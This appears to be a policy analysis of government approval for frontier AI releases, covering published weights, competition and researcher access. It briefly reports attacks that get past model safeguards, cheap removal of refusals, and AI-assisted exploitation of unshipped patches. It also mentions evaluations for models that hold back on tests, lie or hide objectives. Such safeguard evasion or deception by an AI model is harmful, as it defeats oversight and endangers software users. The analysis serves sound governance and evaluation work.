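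The companies involved want written rules, though perhaps not the same ones. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI asked only for a repeatable process for future releases. Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to override restrictions. Some critics of informal licensing therefore still support government control of releases.

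The speed of the two reviews is mildly encouraging. Each took less than three weeks, compared with the 17 weeks between the end of Heron's training and its release. But officials were looking mainly at hacking, and both developers had strong reasons to settle quickly. GPT-5.6's developer had also been discussing the model with the government for some time before the preview began. A board that had to examine biology, hacking and loss of control, write down its reasons and defend them on appeal would take longer.

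It is much less clear whether the interventions made anyone safer. Fable 5 came back with a classifier that blocks one technique of doubtful importance. During the GPT-5.6 preview, outside experts kept attacking the model's safeguards, which was useful, but OpenAI could have arranged this without the government. The delays may also have prevented a serious attack, though that would be very hard to detect. The harm is easier to see, since customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks, including people who were using it to repair software.

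Officials also focused on releases, so a statute that formalised only what they did in June would not cover incidents during testing, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

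## Applying approval to models with published weights

Officials were able to force Fable 5 offline in June because it ran on computers that Anthropic controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, the directive three days later would have shut down the company's own service, but everyone who had downloaded the model would still have it. A requirement for prior approval can stop a developer from publishing weights, but most of the other powers in an approval law become much less effective after publication.

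### Conditions and emergency orders after publication

Heron, the invented model from the approval procedure, got permission for release through an app and an API, without fine-tuning. The table compares that release with one in which the developer publishes Heron's weights.

| Condition or power | Heron as a hosted service | Heron with published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | The developer screens requests and can tighten the filters | Holders can run the model without filters and train away its refusals |
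| No fine-tuning | The developer doesn't offer it | Anyone with the hardware can do it |
| Monitor use and report incidents | The developer can see suspicious use | The developer learns of misuse only if someone reports it |
| Install safety updates | Every user gets the new version | Holders choose whether to install it |
| Emergency suspension | Use stops within hours | The developer's own service and downloads stop, but existing copies keep working |

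Removing a model's refusals costs little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Some models have few refusals to remove. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident while fine-tuning it for something harmless.

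An authority therefore has to judge both the model the developer submits and the most dangerous version someone could plausibly make from it. Heron's developer got around a failed biology test by not offering fine-tuning. A developer that publishes weights can't prevent fine-tuning, so the board would have to refuse approval or wait for the developer to retrain the model.

The developer can forbid certain uses in the licence, but it has little means of enforcing those terms. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit ban in the licence. A law could directly bind anyone who later obtains the weights, for example by making it a crime to remove safeguards, but officials would still have to find out what people were doing on private computers.

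Emergency orders could do somewhat more if they also applied to download sites and to cloud companies that run models for customers. Few people own the hardware to run the largest models, so this would delay many would-be misusers, but not for long. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Foreign cloud companies could also ignore the orders.

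A duty to keep a working shutdown mechanism, as in the AI Kill Switch Act, could amount to a ban on publishing covered models, because developers can't shut down copies they don't control. The law would avoid this if it limited the duty to the developer's own copies.

Because published weights can't be recalled, the right decision can differ between publication and a hosted release even when the test results are the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous model does $1 billion of damage a month and officials notice after two months. If the model is hosted, they can stop the damage at $2 billion. If its weights are published, the damage might continue for two years and reach $24 billion. If releasing a safe model is worth $200 million, then under the earlier rule, *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*), the authority should refuse a hosted release when the chance of danger is above 9.1 percent,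 and refuse publication when it is above 0.83 percent. A model that passed the tests in the earlier example had a 1.16 percent chance of being dangerous, so the authority should allow the hosted service and refuse publication. But if publishing the weights made a safe model worth $300 million, the limit for publication would rise to 1.23 percent and publication would be just acceptable.

### The argument for withholding some weights

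Seger and colleagues argued in 2023 that some highly capable models would soon be too risky to publish, at least at first. They accepted that open-source software had brought substantial net benefits. When programmers publish source code, outsiders who find a flaw can often help fix it, so openness tends to favour defenders.

They expected highly capable models to favour attackers more. Finding a model's flaws takes a lot of time and money, and the fixes are often complicated and hard to carry out. Attackers may also be able to train new dangerous abilities into a model.

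Seger and colleagues thought the models of 2023 were arguably not yet capable enough to cause the most extreme harms. They expected that some withheld models could become safe to publish once society's defences improved. Until then, developers could offer staged release, structured access for researchers and auditors, and more outside involvement in decisions about AI.

### Evidence of added risk

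Defenders of open weights reply that a model's ability to do harm isn't enough to justify withholding its weights, because people can already do harm with search engines, ordinary software and closed models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made the best-known early version of this argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They wanted anyone proposing a restriction to identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, show how much risk open models add and how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions openly.

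"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models", a 2024 paper, found little added risk from using open models to search for software flaws, but considerable added risk from fake intimate images of real people. The same year, the US government's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended building the capacity to monitor them.

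In August 2025, before publishing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI tested how much risk they would add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. It still did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and it was at most slightly more capable at biology than open models people could already download. An authority could require the same experiment, preferably with outsiders doing the training, because OpenAI wanted to publish the models and so had an interest in finding little added risk.

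In 2026 the argument for openness has focused more on defence. Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai argues open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. This is a serious point, because a volunteer who maintains widely used software may never become anybody's trusted partner. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) adds that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos. The argument is weaker for biology, where giving everyone the model does much less to help them protect themselves.

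For hacking, though, the evidence of added risk is stronger than it was in 2024. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's next model in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They did this work for Anthropic, which sells closed models and has an interest in the comparison. The June bypass of Fable 5 also showed that closed models' safeguards can fail. But Anthropic could respond to that bypass by adding a new classifier for all users, which Z.ai can't do for copies of GLM-5.3.

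Measuring added risk also has a weakness when many developers publish weights. Each new model may be only slightly more dangerous than the best one already available, so an authority could approve ten in a row and allow a large total increase that it would not have approved in one step. Refusing the tenth would not remove the risk added by the first nine. The authority would at least need to track the total increase and set a limit on it in advance.

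### What the public would lose

Published weights allow outside scrutiny, and some research is impossible without them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions that some of the institute's work on model transparency depends on access to weights. Structured access could serve much of the same purpose if it were deep enough, but whoever granted it could withdraw it. Publishing weights also doesn't make a model fully open, because nobody can reproduce it from scratch without its training data and code.

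Local control is harder to replace. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone, and the developer can't alter or retire the model. This control is more valuable after the events of June, when Fable 5's customers lost the model for more than two weeks over a dispute in which they had no part. Officials can't switch off a model that runs on users' own machines, which makes emergency orders ineffective but also protects users from mistaken ones.

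Open models also reduce dependence on a single supplier, and they are often cheaper, including for attackers. AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model didn't get as far.

If the authority should count only the risk that a new open model adds, it should also count only the benefit that the model adds. People keep the open models they already have when the authority refuses a new one, and a hospital that wants help with patient notes can probably use last year's model. The loss from a refusal is greatest for people who need the most capable model and can't send their data to its developer.

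### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open models with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on general tests. On 3 December, the leading open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The gap was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

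Open-weight models seem to be further behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), an Epoch AI analysis from October, bases the estimate in its title on GLM-5.3. In July, AISI had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released through most of 2025.

Both kinds of estimate depend on which tests are used. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones, so open models may look stronger on tests whose questions are available to their developers. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

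On these figures, refusing to let Amazon publish Ergo would have achieved very little. Ergo came out on 1 December, four weeks after Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher and can be downloaded by Americans. Refusal would have made sense only if Ergo had been unusually good at something specific and dangerous. If Anthropic asked to publish the weights of Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model in Raschka's comparison, refusing would achieve more. No open model matches it yet, and going by the recent gaps, it might be another two to seven months before one does.

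A refusal could also lengthen the gap, because foreign developers would not get the weights of a better model to build on, though they could still train their models on the outputs of the hosted version.

### What defenders can do with a delay

Mythos Preview gives some idea of how much can be done in the few months before a comparable open model appears. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic's selected partners used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before such a model arrived about five months later. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both the model and much better techniques for directing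 models and filtering their results.

Most of the value of a delay comes from such repairs. In the invented example above, published copies did $1 billion of damage a month for two years. If similar foreign weights would come out five months later, a refusal cuts the damage from $24 billion to $19 billion. If defenders also use those five months to repair half of the weaknesses, the damage falls to $9.5 billion, and the repairs account for almost two-thirds of the total saving.

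But a repair doesn't protect users until they receive it. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) examined Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working one-click attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A rush of repairs can therefore give attackers a list of flaws to exploit. An authority that delays publication of a model's weights to help defenders should wait until most users have the updates, though waiting won't help with software that nobody maintains.

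### Vetted downloads, staged release and hosted trials

An authority could let a developer share the weights only with vetted people. Toh and Jain would allow this for fairly capable models, with identity checks and terms of use, but would keep frontier models behind a controlled interface. They want an independent body to define the tiers.

A single leak defeats an arrangement in which only vetted recipients can download a model's weights. Meta took a similar approach in February 2023, when it gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. If each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights in a year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is 18 percent with 20 recipients and over 99 percent with 500. Hidden marks in each copy might help to trace a leak, but they couldn't reverse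 it. Vetted downloads therefore suit cases where a few well-protected institutions receive the weights, or where a leak would be tolerable.

On 14 August Z.ai announced a staged release of GLM-5.3, in which it would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), believed that no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. If other foreign developers also delay releasing their weights, a domestic delay becomes more useful.

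Two weeks may be long enough to warn partners, but many organisations take longer to install updates. Anthropic's tests showed in September that the delay also didn't produce strong safeguards. A staged release works badly if the weights come out on a fixed date regardless of what the partners find. The authority could instead make publication depend on results, such as how many users have received the fixes.

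The hosted stage gives outsiders time to test a model before its weights are published. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, and the model's weights were due at the end of that month. The two institutes had no power to stop a Chinese developer from publishing the weights, but an authority with a similar report on a domestic model could refuse to approve their release.

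A hosted trial goes further by requiring the developer to run the model as a service before applying to publish the weights. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, suggest keeping a model on a secure, closely monitored API for a sustained period when the evidence about a form of access is unclear. They propose a separate decision for each group of users and each form of access, so a government institute might get the weights while the public gets a chat window.

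The trial would show common kinds of misuse and how often the safeguards fail, but much less about people planning a serious attack, who have good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights. The hosted model would also still refuse harmful requests, so a clean record would be weak evidence about a version with those refusals removed. The authority would need to combine the trial with worst-case training like OpenAI's in 2025.

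Downloadable foreign models currently trail in hacking ability by about six months. By the end of a six-month trial, people could probably download a foreign model comparable to the domestic one, so publishing the domestic model would add little risk. The authority could adopt a rule of approving publication once an equally capable model had been freely available for some months without serious harm. But this rule works only if another developer publishes first, and the first to publish is likely to be the least cautious.

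## Effects on competition between developers

Government approval can affect competition between developers through the fixed cost of complying, delay, developers' influence over the rules, and unequal treatment by the authority. If the authority lets one developer publish a model only after a rival has done so, for example, the delay affects which of them gets the customers. Critics often combine these effects into one charge, that approval protects large companies, but each needs its own evidence. The cost of complying with a rule, for instance, doesn't show whether the rule treats developers equally.

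### The fixed cost of getting approval

If getting a model approved cost every developer a hypothetical $10 million, that would be 0.1 percent of development spending for a developer that spends $10 billion, 1 percent for one that spends $1 billion, and 10 percent for one that spends $100 million.

In *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, Lyons (2026) argues that licensing would reduce the number of competitors because companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI can absorb the cost much more easily than start-ups. Lyons also expects developers to standardise their products to meet the licence conditions, which would leave them fewer ways to compete. This effect depends on what the conditions are. Heron's developer had to give up fine-tuning, which made its product less distinctive, but a rule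 about pathogens or hacking leaves developers free to compete on price, speed and most features.

No country has yet run an approval system for catastrophic risk, so there is no direct evidence of what approval costs developers of different sizes, or of whether fewer companies enter the market once it begins. There are only forecasts. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with a strict early draft of the EU's law. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, compliance would cost about €820,000, or 1.34 percent of a €61 million investment. For one trained with 10²⁶, it would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07 percent of nearly €2 billion. As a share of investment, the smaller developer's cost is about 19 times as large. The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, considers even 1.34 percent negligible.

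These figures probably understate the cost of prior approval. The draft didn't make developers wait for permission, and the estimate includes only €100,000 to €410,000 for outside evaluation. Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a second-level audit at $1 million or more.

Official estimates may be no better. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, a blog post, reports that the Commerce Department expected a proposed reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three industry groups said this was far too low, though they had an interest in making the burden look heavy. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 such estimates in 2018 and found large errors in both directions.

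Many entrants might avoid the cost of complying. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) expects rules for frontier models to cover only a few developers, all with enough money to comply, and Belfield proposes raising the compute threshold over time so that the rules continue to cover only such developers. *Certified Safe* rates the burden on entrants a "shallow" problem because the agency could subsidise them and give them extra help. Entrants at the frontier also tend to be rich. For example, investors valued xAI at $24 billion in 2024.

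This argument is persuasive for a rule that covers only the largest training runs, since a company that can raise hundreds of millions of dollars for chips can usually raise another $10 million, but it is less persuasive for a rule based on what a model can do. If the cost of matching a 10²⁶-operation model falls to $1 million by 2028, as in the forecast that *Certified Safe* cites, a $10 million approval would cost a start-up ten times as much as the training.

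### How a review changes a lead

Reviews change the time between two developers' releases according to a simple formula:

new lead = old lead − leader's review time + rival's review time

The table applies it to a developer that is 90 days ahead.

| Leader's review | Rival's review | Leader's new lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | None | 60 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 90 days |
| 60 days | 30 days | 60 days |
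| 30 days | 60 days | 120 days |

If a developer is three months ahead of a rival, a 30-day review removes a third of that lead when the rival faces no review. If both face the same review, the lead is unchanged, although customers get each model a month later. A rule that applies to both can still change the lead if the authority reviews one developer's models faster, which may happen without favouritism. *Certified Safe* cites research suggesting that companies with many products tend to get faster approvals and have to supply less evidence. Experienced applicants know what the regulator wants, so a newcomer could fall behind under the same rules.

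Competition with foreign developers is harder to address. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releases could let Chinese developers win, including in sales abroad. Congress could require approval for Chinese models sold in the United States, which would make competition there more equal. But if the law also stopped American developers from releasing unapproved models in other countries, a customer in Brazil could buy the Chinese model while the American one awaited approval. Exempting foreign releases would solve this problem, but it would also allow developers to release a dangerous model abroad.

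Recent leads are short enough for a review's delay to matter. By Raschka's count, the weights of China's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after the first closed model with the same scores. A 30-day review of the closed model would have cut its lead to 34 days. The 90-day review in the White House's draft order would have put Kimi 26 days ahead, assuming its developer hadn't needed the closed model's outputs.

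To show that delay harms a developer, a researcher would need to find customers who moved to a rival during the delay and stayed there. The available evidence is mostly about the delays themselves. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11 percent reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, as did 7 percent in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases to regulation, mainly data protection rules. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any, though the study ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models.

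Meta had the highest rate of delays among the four companies, with about 26 percent of its releases reaching the EU late or never. Delays became rarer over time, possibly because regulators had clarified how the rules applied, and GovAI found none for public releases in the first five months of 2026. Delays under a new approval system might also be worst in its first years. But the study compares countries, so it can't show whether the delayed companies lost business to their rivals.

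### Whether large developers want rules that protect them

Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its largest companies, gets a regulator to serve its interests instead of the public's. Critics have made this charge about AI licensing since OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the Senate for licensing in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt that Altman's concern about safety is sincere, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who wrote about utilities that "regulation has often been sought because of the inconvenience of competition."

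Supporters of approval also include people with no model to protect. *Certified Safe* lists Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, alongside Altman. OpenAI's position has changed. In June 2026 it published a framework for federal law. Khan (2026) examines the framework clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank.

OpenAI now wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, and wants this to become compulsory once CAISI has enough expertise. Under its proposal, CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Federal law would also replace state laws on the same risks.

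A company that wanted licensing mainly to keep out rivals would have little reason to give up the licence. Developers have also resisted stricter rules, and the White House shortened its planned 90-day review after the industry objected. Castro says the major developers have generally not objected to giving the government access for testing, so they seem to accept tests but resist long waits. They don't all want the same rules. Khan notes that eight days after OpenAI published its framework, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

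But a company can gain from rules that contain no licence, and Khan finds several places in OpenAI's framework where this could happen:

- CAISI would develop its tests together with the companies it evaluates. Khan thinks this could give them more lasting influence than the statute itself, since the tests determine what counts as dangerous.
- The evaluation and audit requirements could act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that reaches the frontier. OpenAI doesn't specify where the threshold would be or who would pay.
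- Federal agencies would stop using frontier models that lacked a recognised evaluation. If few companies could get one, the government might end up buying from a short list of established developers.
- Developers would get legal protection for sharing safety information. Existing protections of this kind cover narrow facts about cyberattacks. Sharing test methods and lessons about releases could help rivals coordinate on when to release and what standards to meet.

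Khan accepts that CAISI needs the industry's help, because much of the expertise is inside the companies. CAISI could limit the companies' influence by publishing its methods, having outsiders validate them and keeping the final say over their content. Staff who come from a developer should also stay out of decisions about that developer for a time.

These opportunities for capture do not show that capture has occurred. The clearest evidence would be a rule that a large developer had proposed, that burdened its rivals more than itself, and that did little for safety. The shorter review in the White House's order shows that the industry has influence, but it is poor evidence of a plan to keep rivals out because it reduced the burden on every participant.

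### Why a regulator might listen to the incumbent

Established companies can have too much influence even over an honest regulator. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, show this with an economic model in which a regulator must approve a new technology before it is sold. The companies know how good the technology is, but the regulator doesn't. One company, the incumbent, dominates the existing market.

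Companies other than the incumbent earn nothing unless the regulator approves the technology, so any of them that expects to win the new market will recommend approval, even if the technology is harmful. The regulator learns little from such advice. The incumbent is more credible because it has something to lose, but it will recommend approval only if it also expects to win the new market. In the simplest version, with *n* equally capable companies, the chance that it will recommend approval is at most 1/*n*, or 50 percent with two companies and 10 percent with ten. As competition increases, the regulator therefore gets fewer recommendations it can trust, and if it cares mainly about avoiding harm, its chance of approving the technology falls towards zero.

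Callander and Li give the example of FM radio. In the 1930s the incumbent, RCA, told the US communications regulator that FM would interfere with AM broadcasts and with television. The regulator couldn't test these claims and restricted FM, which delayed its widespread use by well over a decade.

In Callander and Li's model, companies can offer the regulator only opinions, not hard evidence. An AI authority that can test models itself is better placed, but tests of frontier models leave enough doubt for the problem to persist. It would be worst where the tests are least informative, for example if an established developer warned that a rival's unfamiliar design was impossible to control. One remedy Callander and Li propose is to delay competition for the new technology, which gives the incumbent more reason to be honest. Better public testing would be a less harmful remedy for AI.

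### Unequal treatment by the authority

A biased authority can change competition even if approval is cheap and normally fast. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June shows how this could happen. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that officials used an "is-informed letter" to impose a licence requirement on Anthropic alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Sales figures for the 18 days of the suspension would show how many customers moved to OpenAI and how many came back.

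Even a large loss of customers wouldn't prove bias, because officials may have had a good reason to treat the models differently. To show bias, outsiders would need to compare many decisions on models with similar test results, and two cases are far too few. With 40 applications a year, they could start to see whether companies that had quarrelled with the administration waited longer.

The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing a competitor in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the possibility could still affect competition, since investors may prefer companies on good terms with the government. Informal control also favours companies with staff in Washington. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) describes developers negotiating with many agencies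 that sometimes disagreed, which would be difficult for a start-up with one lawyer.

### What trusted partners gain

Early access affects companies that don't develop AI. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page says the selective release of Mythos Preview gives defenders a "head start". About 50 organisations had the model at first, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. Lyons praises this as responsible self-policing that needed no government mandate. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that early access went to companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, which were already large enough to be included.

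In ProMarket, a University of Chicago website on competition, Singh argues that the project could break American antitrust law. Partners can fix their products before rivals can, so a rival's product may be easier to attack once the model is public. CrowdStrike, a large security company, got access while smaller ones did not. Partners also share technical information, which could help them coordinate in other ways.

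Singh suggests that Google could pull ahead of competitors by securing its web browser first. Mozilla, which makes a rival browser, also had Mythos and used it to repair Firefox, which weakens the example. When a partner fixes a flaw in widely used open-source software, its competitors benefit too. The partner's advantage is greatest when it repairs only its own product or sells security services based on what the model finds. If customers switched to a partner because it had the model first, that would be evidence of harm to competition.

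Economic theory can easily miss how approval affects competition. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) finds that when a developer and a regulator disagree about risk, requiring a trial with limited users before deciding on full release works better than taxing the developer's sales. The paper compares Glasswing to such a trial. But its model has one developer and identical users, so it can't show the effect on competition or why it matters who gets the product first.

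Who gets early access to a model greatly affects competition, including when officials help to choose. Reddy argues in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that the government's role in selecting partners makes participation in the licensing scheme a competitive asset. A bank that gets a model two months before another bank can check its software first, and an official's judgement may be the only reason it got the model earlier. Antitrust law offers less protection when officials are involved, because the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, doesn't bind the federal government.

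Published criteria would help, especially if any company that met them could apply. The authority could give priority to those who maintain software that many others depend on, allow partners to use the model only for defence, and set a date when exclusive access ends.

### Remedies

Size tiers are the most common way to protect small companies. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that thresholds often exempt some entities from burdensome rules to foster innovation. Under California's SB 53, some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so charging small developers lower fees for approval would be safer than exempting them from the tests.

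Public funding, raised through a levy on developers, could reduce what small developers pay for testing. Suppose three developers spend $10 billion each on development, two spend $1 billion each and one spends $100 million, and each has one model that costs $10 million to test. A levy of 0.187 percent of development spending would raise the $60 million needed. The largest developers would pay $18.7 million each, and the smallest would pay $187,000 instead of $10 million. Each developer would still have to pay its own staff to prepare applications.

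An agency funded by the industry it regulates may become reluctant to upset it. More than half of the FDA's $4.6 billion budget for medical product safety in 2024 came from fees, and *Certified Safe* warns that fees for AI could lead to capture. Congress could reduce this risk by setting a fixed levy in law, so that the agency's income doesn't depend on how many applications it gets or approves.

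A fixed deadline limits delay but doesn't ensure that all developers wait equally long. If every review must end within 60 days, an experienced developer might get its answer in 20 days while a newcomer waits the full 60. The authority should therefore publish its review times by size of developer and offer newcomers early advice. Under OpenAI's proposal, a developer would automatically be permitted to release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Khan objects that this would make the rule weakest when CAISI was busiest, and suggests a limited extension instead.

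Shared test results would help small developers most, because they can't afford to build every test themselves. If ten companies adapt the same approved model, the authority could let them all rely on its original results and test only what they changed. It could also share new attack methods with every developer at once, though it would still have to keep some tests secret. Sharing information through the authority is safer for competition than letting companies exchange it privately, as long as the authority doesn't pass on trade secrets or future release dates.

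Competition authorities could check for the remaining problems, though their public statements have mostly been about other matters. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the British, European and American authorities are concerned with AI partnerships and with who controls data, computing power and cloud services. In February 2026, according to Singh, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on new guidance for collaboration between competitors.

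Singh suggests that developers ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a planned collaboration. The department issued these letters quickly for medical suppliers during the COVID-19 pandemic. For early access, a letter could limit what partners share and how long they have the model to themselves. An approval law could also require consultation with competition officials on the criteria for choosing partners. However, competition officials couldn't judge whether a company was really a security risk, and the Justice Department answers to the same president as the officials who would choose the partners. Excluded companies would also need the same right as developers to receive reasons and to appeal.

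## What access researchers need and who grants it now

Trusted partners get a model early so they can repair software, while researchers want access to check the developer's claims about it. Much of that checking requires more than an ordinary account.

### Forms of access, from queries to training records

The table lists seven forms of access, roughly from the shallowest to the deepest.

| Form of access | A question it helps to answer | Risk it adds |
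|---|---|---|
| Queries | Does the model give worse medical advice to people who write poor English? | Users can train a rival model on the answers or practise getting past the safeguards |
| Queries without safeguards | How much would the model help an amateur grow a pathogen? | A dishonest researcher gets that help |
| Visible reasoning | Did the model fail a test because it couldn't do the task, or because it held back? | The reasoning is valuable training material for a rival |
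| Fine-tuning | How dangerous could someone make the model by training it further? | The study itself produces a more dangerous model |
| Internal activations | Can a probe recognise when the model is lying? | The numbers can reveal how the developer designed the model |
| Weights | Which parts of the network do the model's refusals depend on? | A leak is permanent |
| Documents about training | Did training reward the model for deceiving people? | Competitors could copy the methods |

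*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) groups access to the model itself into three kinds. With black-box access, a researcher sends queries and reads the outputs, sometimes including the model's reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as some activations or the probability the model gave to each possible next word. With white-box access, the researcher has full access to the system and can fine-tune it.

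Deeper access to a model isn't always more dangerous to the public. A version without safeguards still provides only black-box access, but it would be much more useful to a terrorist than a file of activations. Exposing the activations mainly puts the developer's trade secrets at risk. Anyone deciding on a request therefore has to assess public safety and commercial harm separately.

Some questions seem to need deeper forms of access. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which two teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The team with the weights and training data found it, but the team with only API access did not.

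### Structured access and research interfaces

A developer can offer many of these forms of access without giving the model away. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, describes a trained model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. The developer can let people use the model in certain ways without letting them copy it.

Restricting access to a model takes two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around those limits by retraining the model or building their own copy.

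Publishing only part of the information works much less well. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot, DialoGPT, would produce offensive text, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. People could still run the full chatbot if they found substitute code online, but the model was unusable without it.

Shevlane's main example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved customers used through an API. But the paper also suggests letting academics run tests on the inner workings of a private model without receiving a copy of it. Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager developed the idea for outside research in 2023. They described a research API that would let a team use some grey-box and white-box tools without holding the weights. For example, the team might send in a prompt and get back the resulting activations.

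Some research conflicts with the controls on access. Fine-tuning studies require modifying the model, which modification controls are meant to prevent, so the interface has to allow approved retraining on the developer's own computers and keep the retrained model there. Even word probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture to someone who analyses enough of them. Secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware where people can compute on data without seeing all of it, may eventually help. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves currently require all parties to be online at once, and that such tools need to become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

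Critics say structured access concentrates power in the hands of developers. Shevlane replies that developers could hand the access decisions to someone else, or governments could regulate them. An access committee would be compatible with structured access as originally conceived.

### Three access levels and the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. That covers the model, information about it, and time to do the work. The code says that appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes, but not what any of these means in practice. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for tests of dangerous capabilities and matched each to one of the code's phrases:

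- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which they equate with best practice. It might suit a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, their reading of the state of the art. It might suit a model that is significantly more capable than the last one.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, which they class as more innovative. It might suit a very large advance in capability, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the results.

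The matching is their own interpretation, and they say the standards may change. If they are right, a developer could argue that the shallowest level of access satisfies the code. An approval law would need deeper access because the decision to deploy each covered model would depend on its evaluation, which is one of the situations for which they suggest AL3. Heron's board had full access to the weights and was already working at that level.

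Time also limits what an evaluator can find. Charnock and colleagues' categories for length of access run from none before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can rerun tests, fix faulty ones and design new ones for the specific model. This reduces false alarms as well as missed dangers, so a developer with a safe model can also benefit.

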